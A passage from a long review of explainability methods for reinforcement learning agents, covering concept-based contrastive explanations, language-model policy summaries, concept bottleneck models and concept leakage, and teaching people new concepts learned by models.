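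The agent has an internal model of the game. In this model, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, or $\bot$ if the action fails, and $C(s,a)$ is the action's cost. The model can be a simulator or a neural network, as long as the program can try actions in it. Running the first foil through the model gives $\bot$ when the player moves left, which is correct but doesn't explain why the move fails. Replaying the scene might not help either, because a user could watch the failure without recognising its cause.

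The program therefore needs concepts. For each one that the user names, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", the researchers train a concept classifier on examples of states with and without it. The classifiers can use the raw state or the activations inside the agent's network. Together they turn a state into the set of concepts that are true in it:

$$\mathbb{C}(s) = \{\, c_i : c_i(s) = 1 \,\}.$$

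With these concepts one can describe the game by a simple symbolic model, in which each action has a cost and a list of preconditions, the concepts that must be true for the action to work. The symbolic model only has to match the agent's internal model near the plan and the foil. For every state $s$ in that region and every action $a$, it must satisfy

$$a^{\mathbb{C}}\big(\mathbb{C}(s)\big) = \mathbb{C}\big(T(s,a)\big),$$

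where $a^{\mathbb{C}}$ is the symbolic version of the action. In other words, translating the state and then acting must give the same result as acting and then translating. The costs must match as well.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. But their proof uses a separate invented concept for every state, and these would be as unreadable to a user as the taxi's state numbers. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the user's own concepts will be enough.

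### Searching for the missing precondition

The program never builds the whole symbolic model. To explain a failed action, it looks for one precondition that was missing, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer a selective answer to a complete one. The search has four steps:

1. List every concept that was false in the state where the action failed. These are the candidates.
2. Sample nearby states by taking random walks from states in the plan or the foil.
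3. Try the action in each sampled state. If it succeeds, remove every candidate that is false there, since the action evidently works without it.
4. After a fixed number of samples, return a remaining candidate as the explanation. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is insufficient.

The following table applies the search to moving left into the skull, with invented samples. Moving left succeeds in both of them.

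| Candidate | Where the move failed | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | False | True | True | Remains |
| On the top platform | False | True | False | Removed by sample 2 |
| Next to the key | False | False | False | Removed by sample 1 |

The user learns that moving left failed because "no skull on the left" was false. The user does no extra work for negated concepts like this one, because the program adds the opposite of every concept to the list.

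If the user had never mentioned skulls, the two samples would have removed every candidate, and the program would have reported that it needed more concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could then prompt the user for some, perhaps with a saliency map to show where to look. This is an advantage over a surrogate tree, which always gives an answer in whatever features it has. But the program can fail to detect that a concept is missing. Without a skull concept, and with only samples like the first, it would not have removed "on the top platform", and the user would have received a wrong explanation with no warning.

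### Putting a lower bound on cost

The attack on the skull doesn't fail, so no precondition is missing. The program has to show that it costs too much. For an action $a$ and a set of concepts, Sreedharan and colleagues define an abstract cost, which is the lowest cost of the action in any state where all of those concepts are true:

$$C^{abs}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\{\, C(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ are true in } s \,\}.$$

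In the example, attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. The agent's entire plan costs only 20, so the user needs no further detail.

Longer foils require adding up the bounds for each step. In one of the researchers' test problems, a version of Sokoban, pushing a box from a pink cell costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent's plan costs 14, and the user proposes a nine-step foil with two pushes from pink cells. Without any concepts, the explanation can only use a lower bound of 1 for each step, and the total of 9 doesn't show that the foil is worse. Including the concept "on a pink cell" for the two pushes raises the bound to 7 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 27, which is more than the plan's cost of 14.

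Adding a concept never lowers the bound, because fewer states fit the description. The program therefore begins with one concept per step and allows more only if the total is still too low. If the total is too low even with the whole vocabulary, the program again reports that it needs more concepts.

The program estimates each minimum from sampled states, so "at least" is less certain than it sounds. If the samples miss a rare state where an attack has a lower cost, the estimate will be too high. It can't be too low, so a small sample tends to make foils look worse than they are.

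### How confident the program can be

The program gives each explanation a probability of being correct and can withhold those below a chosen threshold. The calculation starts from how common a concept is, because if a concept is true in almost every state, seeing it whenever the action succeeds is weak evidence that the action needs it.

Let $q$ be the initial probability that a concept is a precondition, and let $p$ be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. If the classifiers make no mistakes, then after $n$ successful attempts with the concept present, the formula of Sreedharan and colleagues becomes

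$$P(\text{precondition}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p^{\,n}} .$$

When $q = 0.5$, a concept that is true in 20% of states reaches a probability of 0.99 after three successes, but one that is true in 99.95% of states reaches only 0.51 after a hundred. The second case is realistic because some of the *Montezuma's Revenge* concepts were true in only 0.05% of states, which makes their negations true in 99.95%.

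A single classifier mistake can make the strict search remove the right answer, and a classifier that is wrong 0.28% of the time makes about 1.4 mistakes in 500 states. The researchers saw some of their less accurate classifiers remove every candidate, so in their experiments they used a version of the search that lowers a concept's probability when the classifier doesn't detect it and removes the concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

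The formula assumes that irrelevant concepts are as common where the action works as elsewhere. When the researchers checked this in one Sokoban variant, the largest difference was 0.018. A similar assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to 0.11. The researchers also treated the concepts as independent, though they acknowledged that many of the concepts people listed described similar or even identical things.

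### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method on two screens of *Montezuma's Revenge* and two variants of Sokoban. One variant has the pink cells, and the other has a switch that the player should turn on before pushing the box. In one version of the switch game, pushing the box with the switch off fails, and in another it carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1.

| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Sokoban with switch | Sokoban with pink cells |
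|---|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | The researchers | Six people | Seven people |
| Concepts collected | 10 per screen | 25 | 38 |
| Concepts used, before adding negations | 10 per screen | 18 | 32 |
| Average classifier accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |

The search found the correct explanation in every case. Average confidence was 0.9996 for the switch game and 0.998 for the pink cells. The weakest result was 0.511, for one of the three foils on the first *Montezuma's Revenge* screen, where the missing precondition was a very common concept. The appendix reports a lower average, 0.504, for all three foils on that screen, including the skull, and 0.860 for the single foil on the other screen.

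These low values make the threshold hard to set. The program found the right explanation for the skull and removed every alternative within its budget of 500 samples, but a threshold of 0.6 would have withheld that explanation. The formula scores each concept separately, so removing the others doesn't raise the score of the one that remains. This caution is sensible if the true reason may be missing from the vocabulary, but it also keeps some correct explanations from users.

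The *Montezuma's Revenge* results are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers chose both the foils and the concepts, so they knew the vocabulary contained the answer. The Sokoban results are better evidence because graduate students unfamiliar with the research supplied the concepts after playing the game, and their lists included the switch and the pink cells. The researchers still grouped similar suggestions, discarded four that they couldn't make sense of, and wrote a script to find examples of each remaining concept.

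For Sokoban, the researchers also produced the plan and the foil by playing the game themselves. The search therefore recovered rules of the game, such as that pushing requires the switch, rather than facts about how a trained agent had chosen its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent reasons correctly with its internal model, and they warn that an explanation could earn undeserved trust for an agent that doesn't. Most participants in their user studies preferred the concept-based explanations to simpler ones, but this can't show whether an agent meets the assumption.

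### Where the method would struggle

The experiments covered only deterministic tasks, in which an action always has the same result in the same state. In a task with random outcomes, an action might succeed once without its usual precondition, and the strict search would then remove the right candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues propose simulating the foil many times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome, but they didn't test this.

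The simulated HIV patient is deterministic, so the method could in principle explain an agent's drug choices there. Only the cost search applies, because none of the four drug options ever fails. An explanation might be that stopping both drugs while the immune response is weak has at least a certain cost. The method couldn't be used this way with real patients, since it relies on random walks and nobody can put patients through random sequences of treatments.

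Users also have to supply the concepts, which the researchers admit could be tiring for one person, so they suggest shared databases of common concepts for each field. Every concept needs a classifier, and for *Montezuma's Revenge* the researchers trained each one on about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, or roughly 18,000 labels for ten concepts. Scripts could produce these labels by reading the game's memory. A hospital has no such script for "this patient looks frail", so clinicians would have to label the examples by hand or rely on another model.

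Some concepts also depend on more than the current state. Recognizing that "the virus has come back after treatment" requires a patient's history, so the classifier for that concept would need a sequence of states as input. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a possible extension, along with handling actions that a person thinks of as one step but the agent carries out in many.

### Language models as translators

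Since 2025, several groups have used language models to put an agent's behaviour into words. This makes explanations more fluent, but someone still has to provide the first description of the state. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), hand-written rules turn each view of a grid world into sentences for the language model. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs structured inputs and can't yet use images. These systems still depend on a map $\phi$, and the language model only rewords what $\phi$ provides.

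A language model can also produce a plausible but false account, which researchers call a hallucination. The groups checked for hallucinations in different ways.

*SySLLM* summarises a whole policy. It records 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour, turns them into text and prompts GPT-4 Turbo to describe the patterns. For comparison, six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched videos and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students judged 82% of the model's points correct, with half credit for partial matches. One agent chose its actions at random, and the model's summary correctly described its behaviour as unstructured.

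The students rejected the statement that another agent "frequently checks for walls". A video of an agent turning before a wall can't show whether the agent checked for one. The test has this weakness in general, because Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with what people concluded from the agent's behaviour, and people can misread behaviour in the same way as a language model.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained a language model to write explanations from which a reader can infer the agent's action. The model receives the earlier states, actions and rewards, but not the action being explained, so it can't just repeat that action. Other language models read the explanation and estimate how likely each action is. Each sentence that raises the estimate for the true action earns a reward. Another network corrects for errors in these estimates.

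In battles from the video game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the agent's action from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 58.2% when the researchers had only trained the model on example explanations. Some explanations named the action outright, but when the researchers hid those mentions, the figure fell only slightly, to 74.3%. They also tested explanations on 45 people, but with maths questions instead of the game.

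Whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the agent's next move is a good test of whether the explanation is informative, but a weak test of whether it is true. Suppose the taxi agent is just a table with 500 rows. The explanation "the passenger is waiting to the south, and a taxi should approach its passenger" would let a reader predict the next move, even though the table contains no such reasoning.

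Zhang and colleagues could better check whether an explanation was true, because they wrote the agents' policies themselves and so knew the real reasons for the agents' actions. Their method trains a decision tree to copy the agent, then gives a language model the path through the tree for the current state. In their search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Agents following the "rescue" policy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while agents following the "search" policy explore every room first.

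The most revealing states are those in which both policies choose the same action. The table gives the share of GPT-4's explanations that identified the right strategy in such states, with 20 explanations per figure:

| What GPT-4 received | Agent follows "rescue" | Agent follows "search" |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| No information about the agent's behaviour | 70% | 0% |

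Without the tree, GPT-4 described the agent as a rescuer whatever it was doing, presumably because that is what one expects in a rescue game. Those explanations looked accurate only when the agent behaved as expected. A more capable language model might guess more convincingly, but it couldn't distinguish the two policies using only the task description.

Even with the tree, only 35% of the explanations in the same "search" states identified the agent's immediate goal. Readers can't be relied on to catch the errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false statements and found no significant relation between the marked statements and the false ones. The researchers conclude that systems have to prevent hallucinations at the source.

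*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The agent controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right levels. When an engineer asks a question, a language model selects an established tool to answer it. SHAP scores show which readings influenced an action, a breakdown of the Q-value shows which rewards the agent expects and when, and a simulation shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Another language model then explains the results using the terms of the water system.

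The foil can be as vague as "what if the controller were more conservative?" The program turns this into new pump settings:

$$a_t^{new} = a_{t-1}^{new} + \alpha\,\big(a_t - a_{t-1}^{new}\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's own setting at time $t$, and an $\alpha$ below 1 makes the changes more gradual. If the agent raises a pump from 3 volts to 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the conservative version raises it only to 4. The simulator then calculates the water levels, so the language model doesn't have to predict them.

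For some foils, such as a simple on-off controller, a language model has to write new code. A second model checks that the code does what the engineer asked, and a third helps correct any errors. Kim and colleagues report that the system matched questions to the right tools 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't cover the last step, in which a language model puts the results into words. The researchers assessed that step only qualitatively, so an engineer would be wise to compare the text with the accompanying charts.

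## The view that expert concepts should be built into the agent

Some researchers try to avoid the drawbacks of both shared features and later translation by building the expert's concepts into the agent. The agent still receives raw inputs, but each decision must pass through a concept bottleneck, a layer of named human concepts that the designers choose in advance.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this design for prediction. The map $g$ turns an input into concept values, and the map $f$ turns those values into an answer. For an agent, the answer is an action:

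$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and leave a room. Given an image, $g$ might output "holding the key: yes" and "door: closed", and $f$ would then choose to open the door. Since $f$ receives only these concept values, a person should be able to read everything the choice was based on.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains both maps together by minimising a combined loss:

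$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C .$$

$L_{RL}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which trains the agent to get more reward. $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concept values are from the correct ones, so training requires states with concept labels. $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the reward.

Koh and colleagues also trained the maps separately. In their sequential version, they first trained $g$ to predict the concepts, then trained $f$ on $g$'s predictions. In their independent version, they trained $f$ on the true concept values.

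One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The jointly trained bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a similar network trained without concepts. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The jointly trained bottleneck got 19.9% wrong, the independently trained one 24.0%, and the network trained without concepts 17.5%. The difference between the tasks makes sense because radiologists use those ten concepts to decide the arthritis grade.

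Building the concepts in also made them more accurate. Classifiers added to the ordinary network after training got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, while the bottlenecks got about 3% wrong.

### Correcting a concept

An expert can change a concept value and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can set "bone spur" to "no" and let $f$ compute a new grade. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the result doesn't show how well a radiologist would do.

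Corrections can also fail. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the X-rays, training put little weight on matching the human concepts, and inserting the true values slightly increased the error.

Changing a concept's value shows how the model's output would change, but not how treatment would affect the patient. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Changing the swelling value could then change the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis. Similarly, a doctor who edits "viral load" learns how the agent would respond to a different reading, but not what effect a drug would have.

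Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested corrections on robots playing tag. One team defends a location and the other tries to reach it. The defenders' concepts were which opponent to chase, whether that opponent is close enough to tag, the direction and distance of each opponent, and the attackers' strategy. A "hard" version chose actions from these concepts alone. A "soft" version lacked direction and distance but had a residual, a set of unnamed numbers that also reach $f$. The table shows how often the defenders won:

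| Game | Hard | Soft | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Real robots, concepts corrected | 95% | 0% | – |

In simulation, the concepts helped people understand the agents and also helped the agents themselves, probably because the concept labels gave the network extra guidance about what to learn. But the researchers had designed the concepts to include the information the task required. Without the direction and distance concepts, the hard version's win rate with two robots per team fell from 83% to 23%.

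Real robots move differently from simulated ones, and $g$ made many more mistakes on the real ones. Correcting the concepts restored almost all of the lost performance in the hard version. It didn't help the soft version, which lacked direction and distance as concepts, so nobody could correct them. The real-robot figures come from only about 20 games each, and a program supplied the correct values at every step, which a person could hardly do.

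An expert who corrects more concepts could make the agent perform worse than one who corrects fewer. With real robots, correcting only direction and distance gave an 80% win rate, while correcting everything except the attackers' strategy gave 60%.

### Performance and the choice of concepts

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and uses a decision tree to choose an action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right when the horizontal distance to a flag is more than 15 pixels.

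SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games, and slightly better on five. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant and added extra rewards in some games, and the objects came from the game's memory instead of the image. In the skiing game, SCoBots without this guidance did worse than random play, as did the ordinary networks. When the researchers added realistic errors to the object positions, neural-network versions of the agents did noticeably worse in only one game. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds SCoBots from components trained without supervision.

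The best argument for SCoBots comes from a fault they exposed in *Pong*. Their decision tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so its height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects, and SCoBots trained without it could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

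How much a bottleneck reduces performance depends on the concepts. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) developed an algorithm that chooses them automatically from a longer list. It looks for a small set that separates states with different Q-values, so that states with the same description need similar actions. In a simulated diabetes task where the agent chooses insulin doses, the algorithm scored 44% higher than the best of three simpler methods.

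The same study shows how quickly performance can fall when agents have too few concepts or predict them less accurately. On a pole-balancing task scored from 0 to 100, agents with two concepts never scored above 38, and agents whose concept predictions were 85% accurate never scored above 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy could score 77. In the diabetes task, even 95% accuracy wasn't enough for near-optimal results. These results are a reason to be careful with the claim that concept-based agents perform as well as ordinary ones, which holds when the concepts cover what the task requires and the agent recognises them reliably.

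Agents can also discover their own concepts, as in *Prism* (2026) and *Escaping Local Views* (2026). In *Prism*, a bottleneck didn't measurably weaken a Go player. But when an agent discovers its own concepts, someone then has to work out what they mean.

### The cost of labels

An agent may visit millions of states during training, and the method of Zabounidis and colleagues needs concept labels throughout. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels in three ways:

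- The agent collects states with its current policy and keeps a random selection, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
- Several concept predictors label the selected states, and the program requests true labels only where they disagree most.
- The program trains $g$ on the labels, freezes it, and trains $f$ to collect reward. It then repeats the cycle, since a better policy reaches states that a beginner never sees.

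The earlier method in this table is a single-agent version of the one by Zabounidis and colleagues:

| Task, from images | Concepts | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, earlier method | LICORICE's share of the top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% |
| Key and door | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% |
| Moving obstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% |
| *Boxing* | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% |
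| *Pong* | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | Nearly 100% |

The top reward is the score of an agent that receives the true concept values. The table therefore shows that LICORICE needs few labels, but it doesn't compare LICORICE's agents with one that can use the whole image. Each label also covers every concept in a state, so 300 labels for the key-and-door task contain 3,600 values.

That is a manageable amount of work for a game, but it could take a clinician days if each value required reading a patient's file. Ye and colleagues tried replacing human labellers with GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. With its labels, the agents reached 83% of the top reward on the key-and-door task and 88% with moving obstacles, but less than 25% on the other three tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better. Automatic labels still need checking. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck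 Models* (2026) warns that concepts learned from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may not reflect what is in an individual image.

*CDE* (2025) argues that named concepts vary between environments, so they have to be defined again for each new task. It uses the outlines of objects as concepts instead. This makes the method easier to transfer, but an outline can't express an idea such as "the virus is suppressed".

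*State2Explanation* (Das, 2023) uses concepts without a bottleneck. A separate model learns to match states and actions with concept-based explanations. It provides extra rewards during training and explanations for users afterwards. It helped agents learn faster in Connect 4 and a spacecraft-landing game. But as Ye and colleagues point out, the agent's policy isn't strictly a function of the concepts. The explanation could therefore leave out something that affected the action.

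### Comparing actions by their consequences

A bottleneck describes the present situation, while a doctor may care more about what the agent expects to happen next. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, compute Q-values from such expectations. The designer names a list of features $F$. For each action, the agent predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if it takes that action and then follows its own policy:

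$$Q_F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} F(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

The function $C$ combines the predicted totals into a single Q-value. Since the Q-value depends only on these totals, any preference between two actions must come from differences in them.

The HIV simulator makes a convenient example, because its reward is a weighted sum of free virus, immune response and drug penalty. If the agent predicts the discounted total of each, $C$ can simply apply the same weights. Suppose it compares giving no drugs with giving both drugs for the next five days, and predicts these invented totals:

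| Feature | No drugs | Both drugs | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free virus | 600,000 | 400,000 | +200,000 | −0.1 | −20,000 |
| Immune response | 12,100,000 | 12,000,000 | +100,000 | +1,000 | +100,000,000 |
| Drug penalty | 250,000 | 260,000 | −10,000 | −1 | +10,000 |

The contributions add up to 99,990,000 points in favour of no drugs. To keep explanations short, Lin and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages total 20,000. The lower drug penalty is worth only 10,000, but the immune response outweighs them on its own. The short explanation is therefore "no drugs, because the immune response will be stronger over time".

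The full table is more useful to a doctor who doubts the recommendation. It shows that the agent predicts 50% more virus and gives this almost no weight.

In most tasks, $C$ is a neural network, which has no fixed weights. Lin and colleagues then move gradually from the totals $x^b$ of the rejected action to the totals $x^a$ of the preferred one, and average how strongly $C$ responds to each feature along the way:

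$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b + \alpha\,(x^a - x^b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The number $\theta_i$ replaces the weight in the table. The contributions $\theta_i(x^a_i - x^b_i)$ still add up to the difference in Q-values, apart from small errors in calculating the integral.

In pole-balancing and spacecraft-landing tasks, these agents learned as well as ordinary ones. In a strategy game based on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. Lin and colleagues also checked the predicted totals against simulations, and the errors were small by the end of training.

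The explanations also revealed mistakes by the agent. In one pole-balancing state, the cart was about to leave the left side of the track, but the agent still pushed it left. The explanation showed that the agent gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to avoiding the edge. In the mirror-image state on the right, it chose correctly. The researchers suspect that the agent had rarely been near the left edge during training.

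These explanations don't show why the agent predicts a particular future, because a neural network estimates the totals from the raw state. The doctor in the example would learn that the agent predicts a stronger immune response, but not which readings led to that prediction.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Bottlenecks often pass $f$ a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose an agent gives "virus suppressed" a value of 0.97 for one patient and 0.91 for another. A doctor would read both as "suppressed". But $g$ may have learned to give slightly lower values to patients who have had drug-resistant virus, and $f$ may have learned to choose different drugs for them. The explanation would then leave out the history of resistance that led to the choice.

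Researchers call this concept leakage. It is the main objection to concept bottlenecks because it causes aliasing, as with these two patients. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that models often encode extra information in concepts during training because doing so makes their answers more accurate.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and therefore useless for the task. The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

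The model could do this because the probability that a digit is a four depends on its shape. Some digits look slightly more like a four than others, and $f$ learned to use those small differences.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts allow:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\ 0).$$

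For the digits, this is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. Leakage is easy to miss without such a test because it doesn't hurt the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. High concept accuracy doesn't rule it out either, since "suppressed" is correct for both patients in the HIV example.

### Attempts to stop leakage

In the digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained $g$ before $f$ so that the final task couldn't influence the concepts, but the concepts still leaked. They also tried giving the model an extra unnamed slot for whatever the concepts missed. The slot didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the named ones. Removing correlations between concepts didn't stop the leakage either, because two values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

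Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the small differences that $f$ used in the digit experiment. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to the use of unrounded values. But *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that models with rounded concepts usually perform worse and can still leak information through irrelevant concepts. A long list of yes/no answers can work as a code, since even ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 situations, whatever the concepts are called.

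*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) addresses the cause more directly. Ordinary training rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. The paper adds such a penalty to the loss and reports that the resulting concepts are easier to interpret and correct. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model limited strictly to those concepts lacks useful information.

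*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth accepting. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model with very little leakage identified 48% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73%. Espinosa Zarlenga taught the leaky model to respond properly to corrections by repeatedly inserting the true concept values during training and penalising wrong answers. The five strongest influences on its predictions for each species were much the same as those in the stricter model.

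This is a good argument for using such a model to identify birds, where the user mostly wants the right answer, but it is less convincing for choosing drugs. A doctor could correct a concept and see the recommendation change as expected, yet still not know that the original recommendation depended on one of the 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that a strict model predicts less accurately without explaining more. Still, a strict model can't base its decision on anything its explanation leaves out.

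These leakage tests all used classifiers, so it is unclear how much leakage occurs in agents. LICORICE and embedded self-predictions both prevent the reward from directly changing the concept or feature predictions. This removes one possible cause of leakage, but the digit experiment suggests that some will remain.

Mahinpei and colleagues point out that leakage can also be informative. If a model does much better with unrounded concepts than with rounded ones, the concept list is probably missing something that matters for the task. They suggest that experts respond by looking for new concepts or splitting existing ones into more precise ones.

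## The view that the expert's vocabulary must grow

A concept bottleneck that leaks may be missing a concept the agent needs. The expert may not be able to supply it, because the agent could rely on a pattern that nobody in the field has noticed. Some researchers therefore want people to learn new concepts from the agent and name them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the general case for expanding our vocabulary. The set of concepts people have, $H$, overlaps with the set a machine has, $M$, but $M - H$ contains concepts that only the machine has. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people still don't understand.

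No explanation in existing Go terms could name such a pattern. At best, a translation program like the one Sreedharan and colleagues built would report that it needed more concepts.

Zytek and colleagues concede that using only features experts already find meaningful hides unexpected patterns, and that some of those patterns might reflect real causes the field would want to know about. They suggest that people who want to learn about their field may be content with features that are merely understandable. For example, an HIV researcher could understand "change in CD8 count over the past month" without yet having a reason to think it predicts who can safely stop treatment.

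### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words even if they can describe any new concept with the words they already have, because long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form "houseboat". The researchers also say that a useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys very little.

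Another objection is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite from machines that outperform people, since that performance must depend on knowledge that people lack.

Evidence from chess supports both sides. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read accurately from its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that the tests couldn't read.

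### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues tried their idea on language models. They added a new word $w$ to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt containing the new word, $y_c$ is an answer with the desired quality, and $y_r$ is an answer without it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to produce $y_c$ relative to $y_r$. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

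One new word stood for variety. When the researchers asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included the new word.

To teach people something about Gemma, the researchers trained another word on answers that the model had rated highly or poorly. Asking for an answer that was "extremely good" in this sense produced effusive recipes, while asking for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma gave these answers average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively, so the word captured its preferences only roughly.

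*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested seven words for qualities such as brevity, flattery and wrongness. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between a small Gemma model's normal answers and the training examples. The researchers then had the model describe each word and replaced the word in the prompt with its description. Paragraph-long descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap, while Gemma's first one-word synonyms closed only 25%.

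These results partly support the view that existing words are enough. Most of the paragraphs' shortfall came from a single word, which made the model say "like" more often. For the other six, the paragraphs averaged 92% and the new words 90%. However, people already had names for all these qualities, so a good description was bound to exist.

A harder test was to produce answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability, a quality with no everyday name. Prompts containing a new word for this quality produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing examples instead.

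An agent that reads six numbers and chooses a drug has no vocabulary to extend, so researchers have to find the concept inside its network and teach it to a person.

### Finding candidate concepts

Sreedharan and colleagues asked users for concepts and then trained a classifier for each. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, worked in the opposite direction. Their method, ACE, finds the concepts that an image classifier uses for a class such as "police van":

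1. Cut about 50 images of the class into patches at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Run each patch through the network, group the patches that produce similar activations, and discard the outliers. Each group is a candidate concept.
3. Shift the network's activations for each image towards the group, and count how often this raises the score for the class. A high count means that the concept is important.

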